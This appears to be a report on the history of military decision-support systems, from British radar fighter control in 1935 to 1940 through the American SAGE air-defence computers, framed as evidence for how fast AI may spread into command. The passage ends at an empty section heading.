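# How Fast Militaries Have Adopted Decision-Support Technology, and What This Implies for AI in Command

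## What counts as decision support, and how adoption is measured

Decision-support technology is any system that gathers, combines or interprets information, or proposes actions, for a person who decides. Armed forces have built such systems since the 1930s, when Britain linked its first radar stations to the rooms that directed its fighters. The newest ones use machine learning to find vehicles in satellite images, and language models to draft briefings. Some of the systems in between went from a first working demonstration to full service within five years, while others took twenty, and armed forces also paid for some that nobody ever used. This history is one of the few sources of evidence for how quickly AI will spread through command posts, which it is now entering, and how much officers will come to depend on it.

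This report defines decision support more broadly than usual. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes decision support systems as model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers, and dates them to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. That description excludes a room full of people who take radar reports by telephone and push counters across a map, although such a room does much the same job for a commander. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition for AI systems in which the algorithm may suggest a solution and a human expert can accept or reject it. That condition is worth keeping for every period, because if nobody is in a position to reject the suggestion, the system is making the decision.

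### Showing, recommending and carrying out

A system can show a commander the situation, recommend an action, or carry the action out. This division simplifies the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Showing the situation covers the first two. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so one system may collect radar reports with no human help and still leave every shot to a person.

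Systems that show information usually produce a common operating picture, a shared, current display of where friendly and hostile forces are. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives such a display as an example of an AI system that neither recommends nor decides, but grants that it still influences the commander, as any information does. That influence can be considerable, and a missing symbol may matter as much as a false one. In a fictional battle in the U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual *Command and Control*, a captain searches an electronic map board for nearby friendly units and finds that a neighbouring company does not appear. Either the company is badly lost or somebody has entered the wrong code into its radios. The captain cannot tell which from the screen and sends a sergeant to look.

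A recommending system adds a proposal, for example that a vehicle is probably a missile launcher and worth striking first. Software can also generate and rank several candidate plans, which staff officers call courses of action. Wood and colleagues use a well-known model of combat decisions by the American colonel John Boyd, a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They place building the picture in the first two steps and ranking courses of action in the third.

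American policy draws its main line at the selection and attack of targets. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets the rules for autonomous weapons, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, object that the directive does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action, though such software also influences lethal decisions and can introduce errors into them. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

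### Who decides in a headquarters

A military headquarters consists of a commander and a staff. The staff collect reports, keep up-to-date estimates of the enemy and of their own side, propose courses of action for the commander to choose from, and write the orders. Under the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), commanders make the key decisions and delegate routine ones to trusted staff officers. Staff officers owe the commander a frank opinion before a decision, then carry it out even if it went against their advice. The general in the Marine Corps' story lets the staff argue over the map for a few minutes, then cuts them off and announces a position. One colonel suspects that the general had sometimes already decided and only wanted people to feel involved.

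Commanders already have many advisers, so a software recommendation usually reaches a staff officer first. The officer may discard it, correct it or pass it on as the staff's own view, and the commander may never learn that a plan began as a software recommendation.

The weapon operator works at a console on a ship or in a missile battery and has a narrower question to answer: whether a track on the screen is hostile and whether the rules in force allow fire. A superior often has to authorise the shot. All of this may have to happen within a minute or two, which leaves no time for a staff discussion.

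Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian doctrine, which lists five elements of command: three things a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two things a commander does (making decisions and leading). Both kinds of tool help with making decisions, but an officer who follows a machine's advice into a disaster is still accountable for the result.

A command role is high-stakes when lives depend on the decision, time is short and nobody can undo an error. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (CSET, Georgetown University, 2025) points to the operational level of war, between single battles and national strategy, where commanders must combine a great deal of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions. How much time they have depends partly on the enemy. The U.S. Marine Corps publication *Creating Effective Command and Control* describes decision making as a "time-competitive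 process" in which the side that consistently decides and acts faster gains a large and often decisive advantage. A missile strike on the wrong aircraft cannot be undone, whereas a supply officer can correct a wrong fuel delivery the next day.

High-stakes roles also give people few chances to find out how good a system is. A supply officer learns within weeks whether a demand forecast was right, while an air-defence crew may serve for years without seeing a real attack. CSET's researchers note that combat data are limited, and that no system can remove the uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do.

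### Trusting a machine too much or too little

An officer who has to accept or refuse a machine's output can err by accepting bad output or by refusing good output. Automation bias is following the output when other available evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

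Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's output when it is better than one's own judgement. It can persist even in people who have seen evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than they are.

Kahn and colleagues point out that a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms and may simply use the system as its designers intended. Good performance does not prevent this bias. In experiments they cite, people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

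### Speed and depth

Speed of adoption is the time from the first working demonstration to the first operational use, and from then to use by most of the units due to receive the system. Depth of adoption is how much the organisation depends on the system. A system can be adopted quickly without the organisation coming to depend on it much, and the best evidence for measuring speed and depth separately comes from civilian settings.

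Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, followed 25 major technologies through 139 countries over two centuries. For telephones, they plotted the number of lines relative to national income. The curves for different countries had roughly the same shape, but were shifted right where telephones had arrived late and down where people used them less. The rightward shift measures the delay in adoption, which averaged 42 years across all the technologies, and the downward shift measures intensity of use. Over the two centuries, the gap in delay between poor and rich countries narrowed, while the gap in intensity widened. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a later working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the sample to 31 technologies and obtained similar averages, with a delay of 41 years and an intensity in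 developing economies about half that in advanced ones. These figures describe countries, so they don't predict how long a military headquarters will take to adopt a technology. But the two gaps moved in opposite directions across a broad set of technologies, so we can't assume that delay and intensity move together in an army.

For military systems, depth has four stages.

| Stage | Meaning | Evidence for it |
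|---|---|---|
| Access | The unit has the system and people who can operate it | Deliveries, accounts, licences |
| Regular use | People consult it in ordinary work, alongside the older method | Usage logs, briefings that draw on its output |
| Reliance | The unit has dropped the older method or no longer practises it | Abolished posts, discontinued drills, work that stops when the system fails |
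| Delegation | The system may act unless a person stops it, or without a person | Standing orders, the operating modes that commanders permit |

Adoption stages apply to a particular task in a particular unit, so one product can be at several stages at once. For example, a headquarters may rely on a system's map but ignore its recommendations. The Marine captain with the map board is at the regular-use stage because he consults the screen but still has a sergeant he can send.

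A unit may be right to rely on a display and give up its paper map if the display is better, but it also loses a way to check the display. Automation bias requires contrary evidence that a person could have heeded, and there may be none once the older method is gone. An officer who then acts on wrong information from the display has not ignored any evidence, and the error is harder to catch.

It is less obvious where delegation begins, because many systems have several modes. *Lessons Lost*, a study of aviation automation by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a range of modes. At one end the system only suggests, then it acts with the human's agreement, then it acts unless the human vetoes, and at the other end it is fully automated. Delegation starts at the veto, because the operator must then notice a mistake in time to stop it, whereas a system that needs agreement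 does nothing while the operator hesitates. Delegation also depends on how people use a system, not only on what it can do. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can complete a whole attack by itself under supervision. But the company's chief executive said in 2023, as Just Security recounts, that an operator still makes the final call on whether to strike, so by that account the drone's users have not delegated that decision.

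This report records four dates for each system: the first working demonstration, the first operational use, use by most of the intended units, and the abandonment of the older method. The first two are usually the easiest to find, because developers and defence ministries like to announce them. The third depends on how many units the planners intended to equip, which can change. An army that cuts its plan from 400 battalions to 150 will reach "most" far sooner, even if deliveries don't speed up. The fourth is rarely announced, so a historian has to infer it from a manual that omits the old drill or a training course that closes. Delegation may have no single date, since a commander can permit an automatic mode during one raid and forbid it the next morning.

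A hypothetical case shows that how quickly a system spreads doesn't determine how much headquarters come to depend on it. An army with 100 brigade headquarters buys two systems. One is a map display on tablets, which goes from demonstration to operations in a year. By the third year, ninety headquarters use it daily, but all ninety also keep a paper map and a radio log. When the network fails one night, the duty officer keeps working from the paper map. The other system is a computer that predicts where incoming rockets will land. Trials last six years, money is short, and the fifty-first headquarters receives its computer only in year eighteen. But each headquarters disbands its plotting team within months of delivery, and soon nobody there can do the calculation by hand.

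Counting users would rank these two in the wrong order. Accounts and deliveries show that people have access to a system. Even daily logins may mean only that a superior has ordered everyone to log in, and the totals often come from the contractor or the programme office, which both have reason to prefer a large number. Across the countries and technologies they studied, Comin and Mestieri estimate that intensity of use at the 90th percentile was eight times that at the 10th, which suggests that adopters can differ widely in how much they use a technology. A count can also understate dependence. If one headquarters directs a whole country's air defence and its staff cannot work without their computer, the country depends on that computer even though only one unit has it.

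Anyone forecasting AI in command from earlier systems therefore has to consider each of the four dates separately, because past cases may help to predict some but not others. If the gap between demonstration and first operational use has been fairly regular, a forecaster can estimate when a new tool will enter service, but may still have no basis for estimating when, or whether, officers will stop using the method it was meant to replace.

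## Radar and British fighter control, 1935 to 1940

Britain took about four years to go from the first demonstration of radar to a chain of stations that monitored its east coast day and night. The Royal Air Force (RAF) used the chain a year later in the Battle of Britain. This was the fastest adoption among the early cases. The system combined the radar stations, codenamed Chain Home, with a network of telephones, map tables and controllers that turned radar reports into orders to pilots. It became known as the Dowding system, after Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of RAF Fighter Command. Radar was new in 1935, but much of the network dated from the First World War.

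### The London defences

After German bombers raided London in 1917, Major General Edward Ashmore organised the London Air Defence Area. Observers telephoned their sightings to a central room at Horse Guards, where staff moved wooden blocks across a large map. Watchers around the map told 25 regional control rooms what it showed for their areas, and those rooms reproduced the plots and directed the local guns, searchlights and fighters. According to DeGering's history of early fighter control, *Radar Contact!* (2018), observers reported an airship's position every half-minute. After the war the RAF added a clock face with coloured five-minute segments. Plotters used counters that matched the colour of the current segment, so anyone looking at the table could tell old plots from new ones.

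Before radar, British air defence depended on people who could see or hear the enemy. Concrete mirrors that concentrated engine noise often had a range of only five miles, and the warning time shrank every year as bombers got faster. In exercises in the summer of 1934, the RAF ended up telling the defending controllers in advance where the bombers would be, and 70 per cent of the bombers still reached London without seeing a fighter. By the time anyone proposed radar, the RAF knew it lacked early warning.

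### From a death ray to Daventry

In January 1935 a new Air Ministry committee under the scientist Henry Tizard was considering whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. The ministry consulted Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the government's Radio Research Station. He asked his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, how much radio power would heat eight pints of water from 98 to 105 degrees Fahrenheit five kilometres away, without saying why. Wilkins guessed that the question was about a death ray and calculated that it was far beyond any existing equipment. But he remembered a Post Office report that passing aircraft disturbed radio reception, and suggested using the effect to detect them. A bomber's wings, about 25 metres across, would reflect 50-metre waves well, because a metal rod half a wavelength long acts as an aerial.

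The two men sent the committee a short memorandum in January and a fuller one, with calculations, in February. Dowding, then responsible for research at the Air Ministry, wanted a demonstration before he paid for anything. On 26 February, a Heyford bomber flew near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry while Watson-Watt's team watched a receiver for reflections. The team could follow the bomber out to about eight miles in this test, which IET Archives treats as the precursor of British radar.

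The Daventry equipment could detect an aircraft but could not measure its distance. To do that, the team needed a transmitter that sent short pulses, whose echoes they could time. By the end of July the team had detected aircraft at up to 39 miles, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). In September the ministry approved five coastal stations, although nobody had yet built a prototype station.

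### The Biggin Hill trials

Before radar was ready, Tizard wanted to know what controllers could do with its warning. On 5 August 1936 a small team of RAF officers and a scientist began interception trials at Biggin Hill, a fighter station south-east of London. Campbell, in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, reconstructs the trials from the correspondence of her father, Sholto Douglas, who arranged them for the Air Ministry. Up to April 1937 the trials used no radar and controllers got the bomber's position by other means, so the results concern only the method of control.

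At first the controllers calculated each interception with trigonometry and mechanical aids, which took too long. Tizard offered a rule that a person could apply at a map table. The controller draws a line from the fighters to the bombers, measures the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and sends the fighters off at the same angle on the same side of the line. The two courses and the line form an isosceles triangle, so if both formations fly at the same speed, they meet at its tip.

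In one example, the bombers are 40 miles due east of the fighters, on a heading of 320 degrees. That is 50 degrees off the line from the bombers to the fighters, which runs due west at 270 degrees. The fighters therefore fly 50 degrees off their own line to the bombers, which runs due east at 90 degrees, on a heading of 40 degrees. Each side flies 20 miles divided by the cosine of 50 degrees, or about 31 miles. If both fly at 200 miles an hour, they meet after a little over nine minutes. Fighters flying at 250 miles an hour would arrive almost two minutes early and have to wait or turn.

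The rule also made corrections easy. After three minutes both formations have flown ten miles, and the bombers are still due east of the fighters, now 27 miles away. If the bombers turn to 300 degrees, their course is 30 degrees off the line, and the controller turns the fighters to 60 degrees. The turn was hard to notice, because a controller could infer a new course only from several successive plots. At 200 miles an hour, a formation covers more than three miles in every minute of delay. During one trial Wing Commander Eustace Grenfell, who commanded the station, saw that a colleague had given the fighters a wrong heading. He had no time to work out another angle, so he called a correction by eye, and the pilot made the interception. Tizard concluded that an experienced controller could do much of the work by judgement, and the trials later showed that the best controllers could handle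 up to four interceptions at once.

An official account that Campbell quotes credits the practical results to the freedom senior officers gave the station. The men who would use the technique in war had worked it out themselves. Relations higher up were worse, and in December 1937 Dowding complained that he had learned of the next trial programme only by chance.

### Bawdsey and the filter room

Radar itself took longer to become dependable. Watson-Watt's team had moved to Bawdsey Manor on the Suffolk coast, the planned site of the first station, and the team's first air exercise, in September 1936, failed. Dowding was once watching the screens for the attackers when he heard them fly overhead. By April 1937, with a new receiving tower, operators routinely plotted aircraft out to 80 miles and could estimate their height to within 2,000 feet.

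Two more stations opened that summer, and several stations could now report the same aircraft in different places. A group at Bawdsey under the scientist E. C. Williams worked on how to reconcile the reports. According to a recollection in *Radar Personalities*, an early attempt to display results automatically was so unreliable that the developers soon discarded it and used the telephone. Williams's team flew test aircraft along known tracks to measure each station's errors. They also found that RAF operators who had watched the screens for two or three hours a day over six months were better at reading them than the scientists who had developed the equipment.

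The result was the filter room. It moved to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, north-west of London, and began operating there on 8 November 1938. Five radar stations had already kept continuous watch through the Munich crisis that September.

### How a radar report became an order

When a raid approached Kent, operators at each station that detected it read its distance and direction, estimated its height and the number of aircraft, and converted its position into a map reference. They telephoned these details to the filter room, where plotters put a coloured counter on a large table map.

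The radar stations measured distance to within a mile or two, but their directions were poor. An error of 12 degrees, the worst the equipment should have produced, would misplace an aircraft 80 miles away by about 17 miles. The filterers therefore relied on distance wherever they could. If one station put a raid 60 miles away and its neighbour put it at 70, they drew an arc of the right radius around each station and plotted the raid where the arcs crossed. Once they were confident that a cluster of counters was one formation, they replaced it with a single block showing a track number, a height and an estimated strength. Every room in the country then used the same track number for that formation.

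Tellers telephoned the track to the operations rooms of the fighter groups, which each defended a region, and to those of the sectors within each group. Staff there reproduced only the part of the map that concerned them. Once a raid crossed the coast, Chain Home could no longer follow it, because the stations faced out to sea. Volunteers of the Observer Corps, which had grown out of the earlier London defences, then tracked it by eye and ear and reported through their own centres.

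The group commander looked down on the table from a gallery and decided which squadron should meet which raid. A board on the wall listed the state of each squadron: "available" meant airborne within 20 minutes, "readiness" within five, and "standby" within two, with the pilots already in their cockpits. The group then telephoned the sector, which ordered the squadron to take off. A sector controller then guided the squadron by radio, using the equal-angles method. "Vector zero-nine-zero, angels two-zero" meant fly due east at 20,000 feet. Once the squadron leader saw the enemy, he took over and chose how to attack.

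In the terms set out earlier, the system showed a picture, and people made every recommendation and decision. It still took away the freedom to go looking for the enemy, which pilots valued. Dowding, Tizard and the physicist Patrick Blackett went in person to persuade pilots to follow directions from the ground. Fighter Command also tended to pick former pilots as sector controllers, because airmen were inclined to ignore orders from desk officers.

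### Barking Creek

In August 1939 Bomber Command staged a large mock air attack on Britain, and Dowding reported that his fighters normally tracked and intercepted daylight raids with ease. On the morning of 6 September, three days into the war and less than four weeks after the exercise began, the system directed fighters against a raid that did not exist. Spitfires of 74 Squadron mistook Hurricanes of 56 Squadron for German aircraft and shot down two of them, killing Pilot Officer Montague Hulton-Harrop. The incident became known as the Battle of Barking Creek.

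A common explanation is that a radar station showed aircraft flying inland, behind it, as aircraft out at sea. Each squadron that took off to meet the raid would then have made it look bigger. Whatever the first error was, Chain Home could not tell a British aircraft from a German one. The exercise had given little warning of how dangerous that could be, because nobody in it was firing.

The RAF had foreseen the problem. Campbell records that the 1937 trials had considered how to tell friendly bombers from hostile ones, and that Bawdsey had the beginnings of a method. Two remedies reached the squadrons after Barking Creek. From early 1940, a device called pip-squeak made a fighter's radio send a regular signal. Three ground stations about 30 miles apart took bearings on it, and the sector located its fighters from the point where the bearings met. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sets,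 which answered a radar pulse so that the echo looked different on the screen, were not available in quantity until October 1940, when the main daylight battle was nearly over.

### The interception figures

Historians often quote a rise in interception rates from below half to about 90 per cent. The figures come from different kinds of flying.

| Occasion | Conditions | Result | Where the figure comes from |
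|---|---|---|---|
| Biggin Hill, first series, 1936 | Straight course, agreed height | 26 of 28 runs | Campbell |
| Biggin Hill, end of 1936 | Height known and constant | Over 90% | The historian David Zimmerman |
| Biggin Hill, end of 1936 | Bombers changed height, or fighters arrived below them | About 60% | Zimmerman |
| Biggin Hill, to April 1937 | Height, speed and course all changing | 85% of 20 runs came within three miles | Campbell |
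| Patrols without radar control | Pre-war flying; also France in 1940 | 30% typical, 50% excellent | Air Ministry pamphlet, 1941 |
| Battle of Britain | Early operations | About 75% | Air Ministry pamphlet, 1941 |
| Battle of Britain | Average over the battle | About 90% | Air Ministry pamphlet, 1941 |

In the trials, a run was a single attempt against a target that the controllers knew was coming. The wartime figures measure how often fighters that took off met the enemy, and they come from a pamphlet the ministry published during the war. They also leave out when the fighters arrived. On 24 August 1940, disappointingly few squadrons reached the German formations before the bombs fell. Two days later Air Vice-Marshal Keith Park, who commanded the group defending London and the south-east, ordered formation leaders to report what they saw as soon as they sighted the enemy. A hundred bombers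 on a clear day are also much easier to find than one Blenheim on a training flight, and the summer of 1940 was unusually fine.

The improvement over standing patrols was probably real and large, because a fighter that waits on the ground until the enemy's course is known does not use fuel patrolling empty sky. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, and the 60 per cent from the trials may be a better guide than the 90 per cent to how well the method worked against an enemy who did not cooperate.

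Dowding wrote a despatch in 1941 that was published as *The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946). He reports that the main radar stations had an average range of about 80 miles and missed all aircraft below 1,000 feet. Smaller stations with a range of about 30 miles covered the gap but could not measure height accurately. Operators' estimates of aircraft numbers were also poor. On 15 August, operators in the north, who had seen less of the fighting, reported about 30 aircraft where the fighters found more than 100.

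The volume of reports could also overwhelm the system. In January 1940 an internal research report criticised the filter room's "appallingly low standards", and in the mass raids of late summer the chain sometimes became saturated, so the filter room had to ask some stations to stop reporting. Critics wanted to move filtering to the groups, so that overloading or bombing one room could not deprive every group of radar information. Dowding refused until the Air Staff overruled him on 1 October, then delayed the change until all his fighters had newer IFF sets.

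### Radar without the organisation

On 7 December 1941, two American privates with a working radar set at Opana on Oahu, Hawaii, detected a large formation to the north at 7.02 a.m. and telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter. The centre's scheduled watch had ended at seven, and most of the staff had gone to breakfast. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot who had been in the room only once before, knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California and told the operators not to worry. They went on plotting the Japanese aircraft until 7.40, but no fighter took off in response to their report.

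DeGering calls this a failure of organisation more than of technology, and a comparison with Bentley Priory supports him. Tyler had no track of the B-17s to compare with the report, and no trained staff to ask. But the first radar sets had reached Hawaii only that July, and two officers responsible for the warning system had returned on 4 December from a visit to the mainland to see how such a system worked. Five months after the Daventry test, Britain could not have stopped a raid either. Oahu was also at peace, which matters a good deal in deciding whether an unexplained formation is an attack.

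Germany had excellent early-warning radar sets, called Freya, before the war. On 18 December 1939, one of them detected British Wellington bombers an hour away from the naval base at Wilhelmshaven, but its operators had no direct line to the fighters. More than 100 German aircraft took off, and fewer than half found the bombers. Even so, they shot down about half of the Wellingtons, in daylight and clear weather.

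The Germans developed controlled interception later than the British, mainly to counter British night bombers. From the summer of 1940 General Josef Kammhuber organised a belt of defended zones, where ground controllers eventually used one radar to track the bomber and another to track the fighter. German commanders had less reason than the British to work on interception in the 1930s because they had expected to do the bombing. Their intelligence staff also underestimated the British control system. A report on the RAF dated 16 July 1940 did not mention it, and another on 7 August predicted that it would tie fighters to their home areas and make them less flexible.

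Both cases show that good radar did little for fighter pilots who could not get its information quickly. The cases are too few, and too different from Britain, to show which part of the British system mattered most. Hawaii, for example, lacked trained staff, a way to identify aircraft, a full-time watch and any expectation of attack, all at once. The cases also do not show how much the control system mattered compared with other reasons the RAF held out in 1940, such as aircraft production, the short time German fighters could spend over London, and Germany's switch from attacking airfields to bombing the capital.

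### How fast and how deep

The first of the four adoption dates is 26 February 1935, the day of the Daventry demonstration, if the technology demonstrated is taken to be detection by radio. The date of first operational use is less certain. DeGering says the RAF took over the Bawdsey station in March 1937, while a Historic England chronology gives May, and full operation from 24 September. On either account, first operational use came between two and three years after Daventry. The east coast chain began its constant watch on Good Friday, April 1939, a little over four years after the demonstration. That is a fair date for use by most of the intended stations, though the plans soon changed. When German aircraft began flying from captured French airfields in 1940, Dowding found the defences of the south and west of England "very incomplete".

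No single date marks the end of the older method. Fighter Command could not have gone back to standing patrols in 1940, because it had too few fighters to keep enough in the air, and Dowding wrote that the radar warnings "could have been obtained by no other means". The command had come to rely on radar for warning over the sea, but over land it depended on the Observer Corps as much as before, and the new system had given the observers more to do.

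The four years also leave out the time the RAF had spent on the rest of the system. Ashmore's map table, regional control rooms and telephone reports were working in 1918, and the RAF kept and improved them through the 1920s. Counted from 1918, the whole system took about twenty years, and radar supplied the one thing it lacked near the end. A forecaster who takes four years as typical for a new tool is assuming that the people, the telephone lines and the habit of acting on reports are already in place, as they were in Britain but not on Oahu. After the war, air forces went on moving counters by hand on plotting tables until computers such as the American SAGE system took over the work.

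## The SAGE air-defence computers, 1949 to 1983

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was a network of computers that the US Air Force used to direct the air defence of North America from 1958 to 1983. The computers did much of the work that plotters, filterers and tellers had done by hand in Britain's Fighter Command. The first SAGE site opened almost eight years after the first test, in September 1950, whereas Britain had needed about four years to get a whole coastal radar chain working. By the time the last site opened, in 1963, the Soviet Union could also attack with missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

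### Why manual plotting failed

In the Dowding system, a plot could be five minutes old by the time a controller used it. A bomber flying at 225 miles an hour covers about 19 miles in five minutes, but a jet flying at 600 covers 50. More plotters could have handled more aircraft, but every report would still have passed by voice from person to person.

The other problem was that bombers could evade radar by flying low. In 1949 George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), visited an American radar station and found wartime equipment and barely trained operators. He wrote to the Air Force's scientific advisers, and within weeks he was chairing a committee on air defence. MIT later founded MIT Lincoln Laboratory to carry out the committee's ideas. According to the laboratory, the committee reasoned that a bomber's crew could detect a radar's signal well before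 the radar could detect the bomber, then descend and pass under the beam. The crew would need to fly low for only about a tenth of the journey, so the bomber would lose little range.

The curve of the earth hides low-flying aircraft from distant radars. The range in miles at which a radar near the ground can detect an aircraft is roughly the square root of twice the aircraft's height in feet, or about 245 miles at 30,000 feet and 32 miles at 500. The area a radar covers grows with the square of its range, so watching a country at 500 feet takes about sixty times as many radars as watching it at 30,000. The real ratio was lower, because few radars had the power to detect aircraft 245 miles away, but the committee still concluded that the stations had to be close together. Each extra station would also produce its own reports of the same aircraft. Britain's filter room had sometimes been overloaded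 in 1940 with far fewer stations, so the committee wanted the radars to report straight to a computer.

### From radar echo to interceptor

SAGE divided the country into sectors. Each had a direction centre, a four-storey concrete building with more than 100 operator stations and a 250-ton IBM computer, the AN/FSQ-7. Equipment at the radar sites turned echoes into digital messages and sent them to the centre by telephone line. The computer combined the messages from all the sector's radars and displayed the result on the operators' screens.

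To start a track, an operator pointed a light gun, a hand-held light sensor, at a blip on the screen and pulled the trigger. The screen drew its symbols one at a time, so the computer could identify the selected blip by when the gun sensed a flash. The computer then followed the aircraft from one radar return to the next, updating its position, speed and heading.

The staff then had to find out whose aircraft it was. About 600 civil flights approached the continent every day, and the centre compared each track with the flight plans that airlines had filed. If a track matched no plan, the staff tried to reach the pilot by radio, and if that failed, a fighter took off to look. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* describes a 1961 exercise in which reporters watched this work at the New York sector. Operators first marked each blip P for "pending", then changed it to F for "friendly"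 or K for "faker", the exercise's word for an attacker.

The computer worked out which fighters and missiles could reach a hostile track, and an officer chose among them. For a fighter, the computer then calculated an interception course and corrected it as new radar data came in. Some fighters received the course by radio data link, straight into the autopilot. Others, such as the F-104, were too small to carry the equipment, so a controller read the course to the pilot. The computer also guided the Bomarc, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, until its final dive, but an officer had to launch it from a console with a key.

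People made the most important decisions in SAGE: which radar clutter to filter out, when to start a track, how to judge a doubtful aircraft and which weapon to send. The Air Force delegated only steering to the computer. A fighter on data link followed the computer's course unless the pilot took over.

### From Whirlwind to the first direction centre

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Valley's committee began meeting the following January and soon needed a computer that could process radar data as they arrived. Manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot when he telephoned them. He found a suitable computer on his own campus, where Jay Forrester's group was building Whirlwind for a flight simulator that the Navy was about to drop.

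Whirlwind then had five words of random-access memory and 27 words of read-only memory. In September 1950 an aircraft flew past a radar at Hanscom Field, near Boston, and a telephone line carried its position to Whirlwind's monitor. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), an engineer's memoir of the project, dates the first automatic interception with Whirlwind to April 1951.

MIT's president did not want to run another large military laboratory and asked for a study first. The study, Project Charles, lasted from February to August 1951 and backed a centralised system built around a digital computer. According to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, the Air Defense Command's official history, the study predicted that an automated system covering one air division, a region of the country, could be in place by the end of 1956. The Air Defense Command ran the Air Force's fighters and radars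 at home and would be the system's main user. In February 1952 the Secretary of the Air Force promised MIT whatever money it needed.

Lincoln Laboratory first built a small working model, the Cape Cod System, which used radars around eastern Massachusetts and the Whirlwind computer. Whirlwind's memory failed every two hours on average until August 1953, when engineers began installing a new type that used magnetic cores. The new memory failed about once every two weeks. By September the model could track 48 aircraft and control ten interceptions at once. Trials ran from October 1953 to June 1954, with flights on two afternoons a week, and the laboratory was very pleased with the results.

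Harder tests followed between November 1955 and January 1956, when bombers made 50 attacking flights against Boston. The defenders sent up 62 fighters, and 24 of them made successful interceptions. In 1957 the laboratory reported an interception rate of almost 100 per cent, provided that the attackers did not outnumber the interceptions the system could direct. That is a major limitation, because an enemy would try to send more bombers than the defence could handle.

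The Air Defense Command and the laboratory published a detailed operational plan on 7 March 1955. The first direction centre, at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, became operational on 26 June 1958. Jacobs dates full deployment to 1963, with 22 sectors in the United States and one in Canada.

### The missed dates

In the summer of 1952, about thirty scientists met at Lincoln Laboratory to review US air defences. Later accounts say that this Summer Study recommended computerised direction centres by 1954. The first centre opened three and a half to four and a half years after that target, and the full network about nine years after it.

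However, the 1954 target is weak evidence of bad forecasting. It seems to come from a March 1953 magazine article by the physicist Ralph Lapp and the columnist Stewart Alsop, who was then campaigning in print for the group's ideas. McMullen describes the group's recommendations in detail but doesn't give that date. The scientists expected the Soviet Union to have enough bombers to cripple the United States within two or three years, so they may have thought a defence was necessary by 1954. Nobody could have met that target, because the National Security Council approved automation only in October 1953 and IBM received its first production contract the following February.

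The official schedules are a fairer test, and the size of the forecast error depends heavily on the schedule chosen. McMullen gives the main schedules.

| Schedule | First centre due | Last centre due | Direction centres | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | January 1957 | January 1961 | 46 | |
| March 1955 | March 1957 | November 1960 | 32 | Each computer could take in more radars, so sectors grew |
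| December 1955 | July 1957 | March 1962 | 32 | Late building work and radar-site equipment; spending cuts |
| December 1956 | July 1958 | March 1962 | 32 | Master computer program almost a year late |
| January 1957 | July 1958 | September 1962 | 32 | Doubts about buying computers that would soon need more memory |
| November 1957 | July 1958 | September 1963 | 29 | Freeze on construction; slower computer production |
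| June 1958 | Opened that month | July 1963 | 29 | Faster building and shorter tests |

The first direction centre opened about 18 months later than the Air Defense Command had planned in January 1954. Delays to the master program, which the computer used to run a direction centre, accounted for twelve of those months. Lincoln Laboratory had too few programmers and too little time on the one prototype computer where they could test their work. Engineers also needed that machine to test hardware, and the Air Force needed it to train its first crew and to show to visiting officials. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, took on much of the programming, and within about twenty months its SAGE division had a thousand people, more than the rest of RAND.

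Late buildings and problems with the equipment that sent radar data to the computer added another four months of delay. The equipment's designers had expected the simplest version to need 800 vacuum tubes, but by the end of 1955 it needed 3,300, and the manufacturer had not delivered any sets.

The completion date slipped mainly because of money and doubts about the system. In late 1956 some Air Force officers argued that the early computers could follow only 100 aircraft instead of the specified 400, and that it made no sense to buy many of them before a larger memory was ready. General Earle Partridge, who had just left the Air Defense Command to lead the joint command above it, wanted the system quickly, whatever its capacity, because he thought even a degraded SAGE would be a vast improvement on manual plotting.

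Like the RAF in 1935, the Americans already had map tables, telephone lines and controllers, and by the end of 1950 they were building a network of 75 radar stations. This organisation saved them much less time than the RAF's had saved Britain, because they still needed a computer program larger than any written before.

The date by which SAGE had reached most of its intended sites depends on which plan is used to count them. If the Air Force kept to its June 1958 schedule, more than half of the 23 sectors it finally equipped were working by March 1960, but half of the 32 sectors planned in 1955 were not working until December 1960. The 1954 plan called for 46 direction centres, and SAGE had reached only half that number when the Air Force declared it complete.

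### Preparing the Air Force

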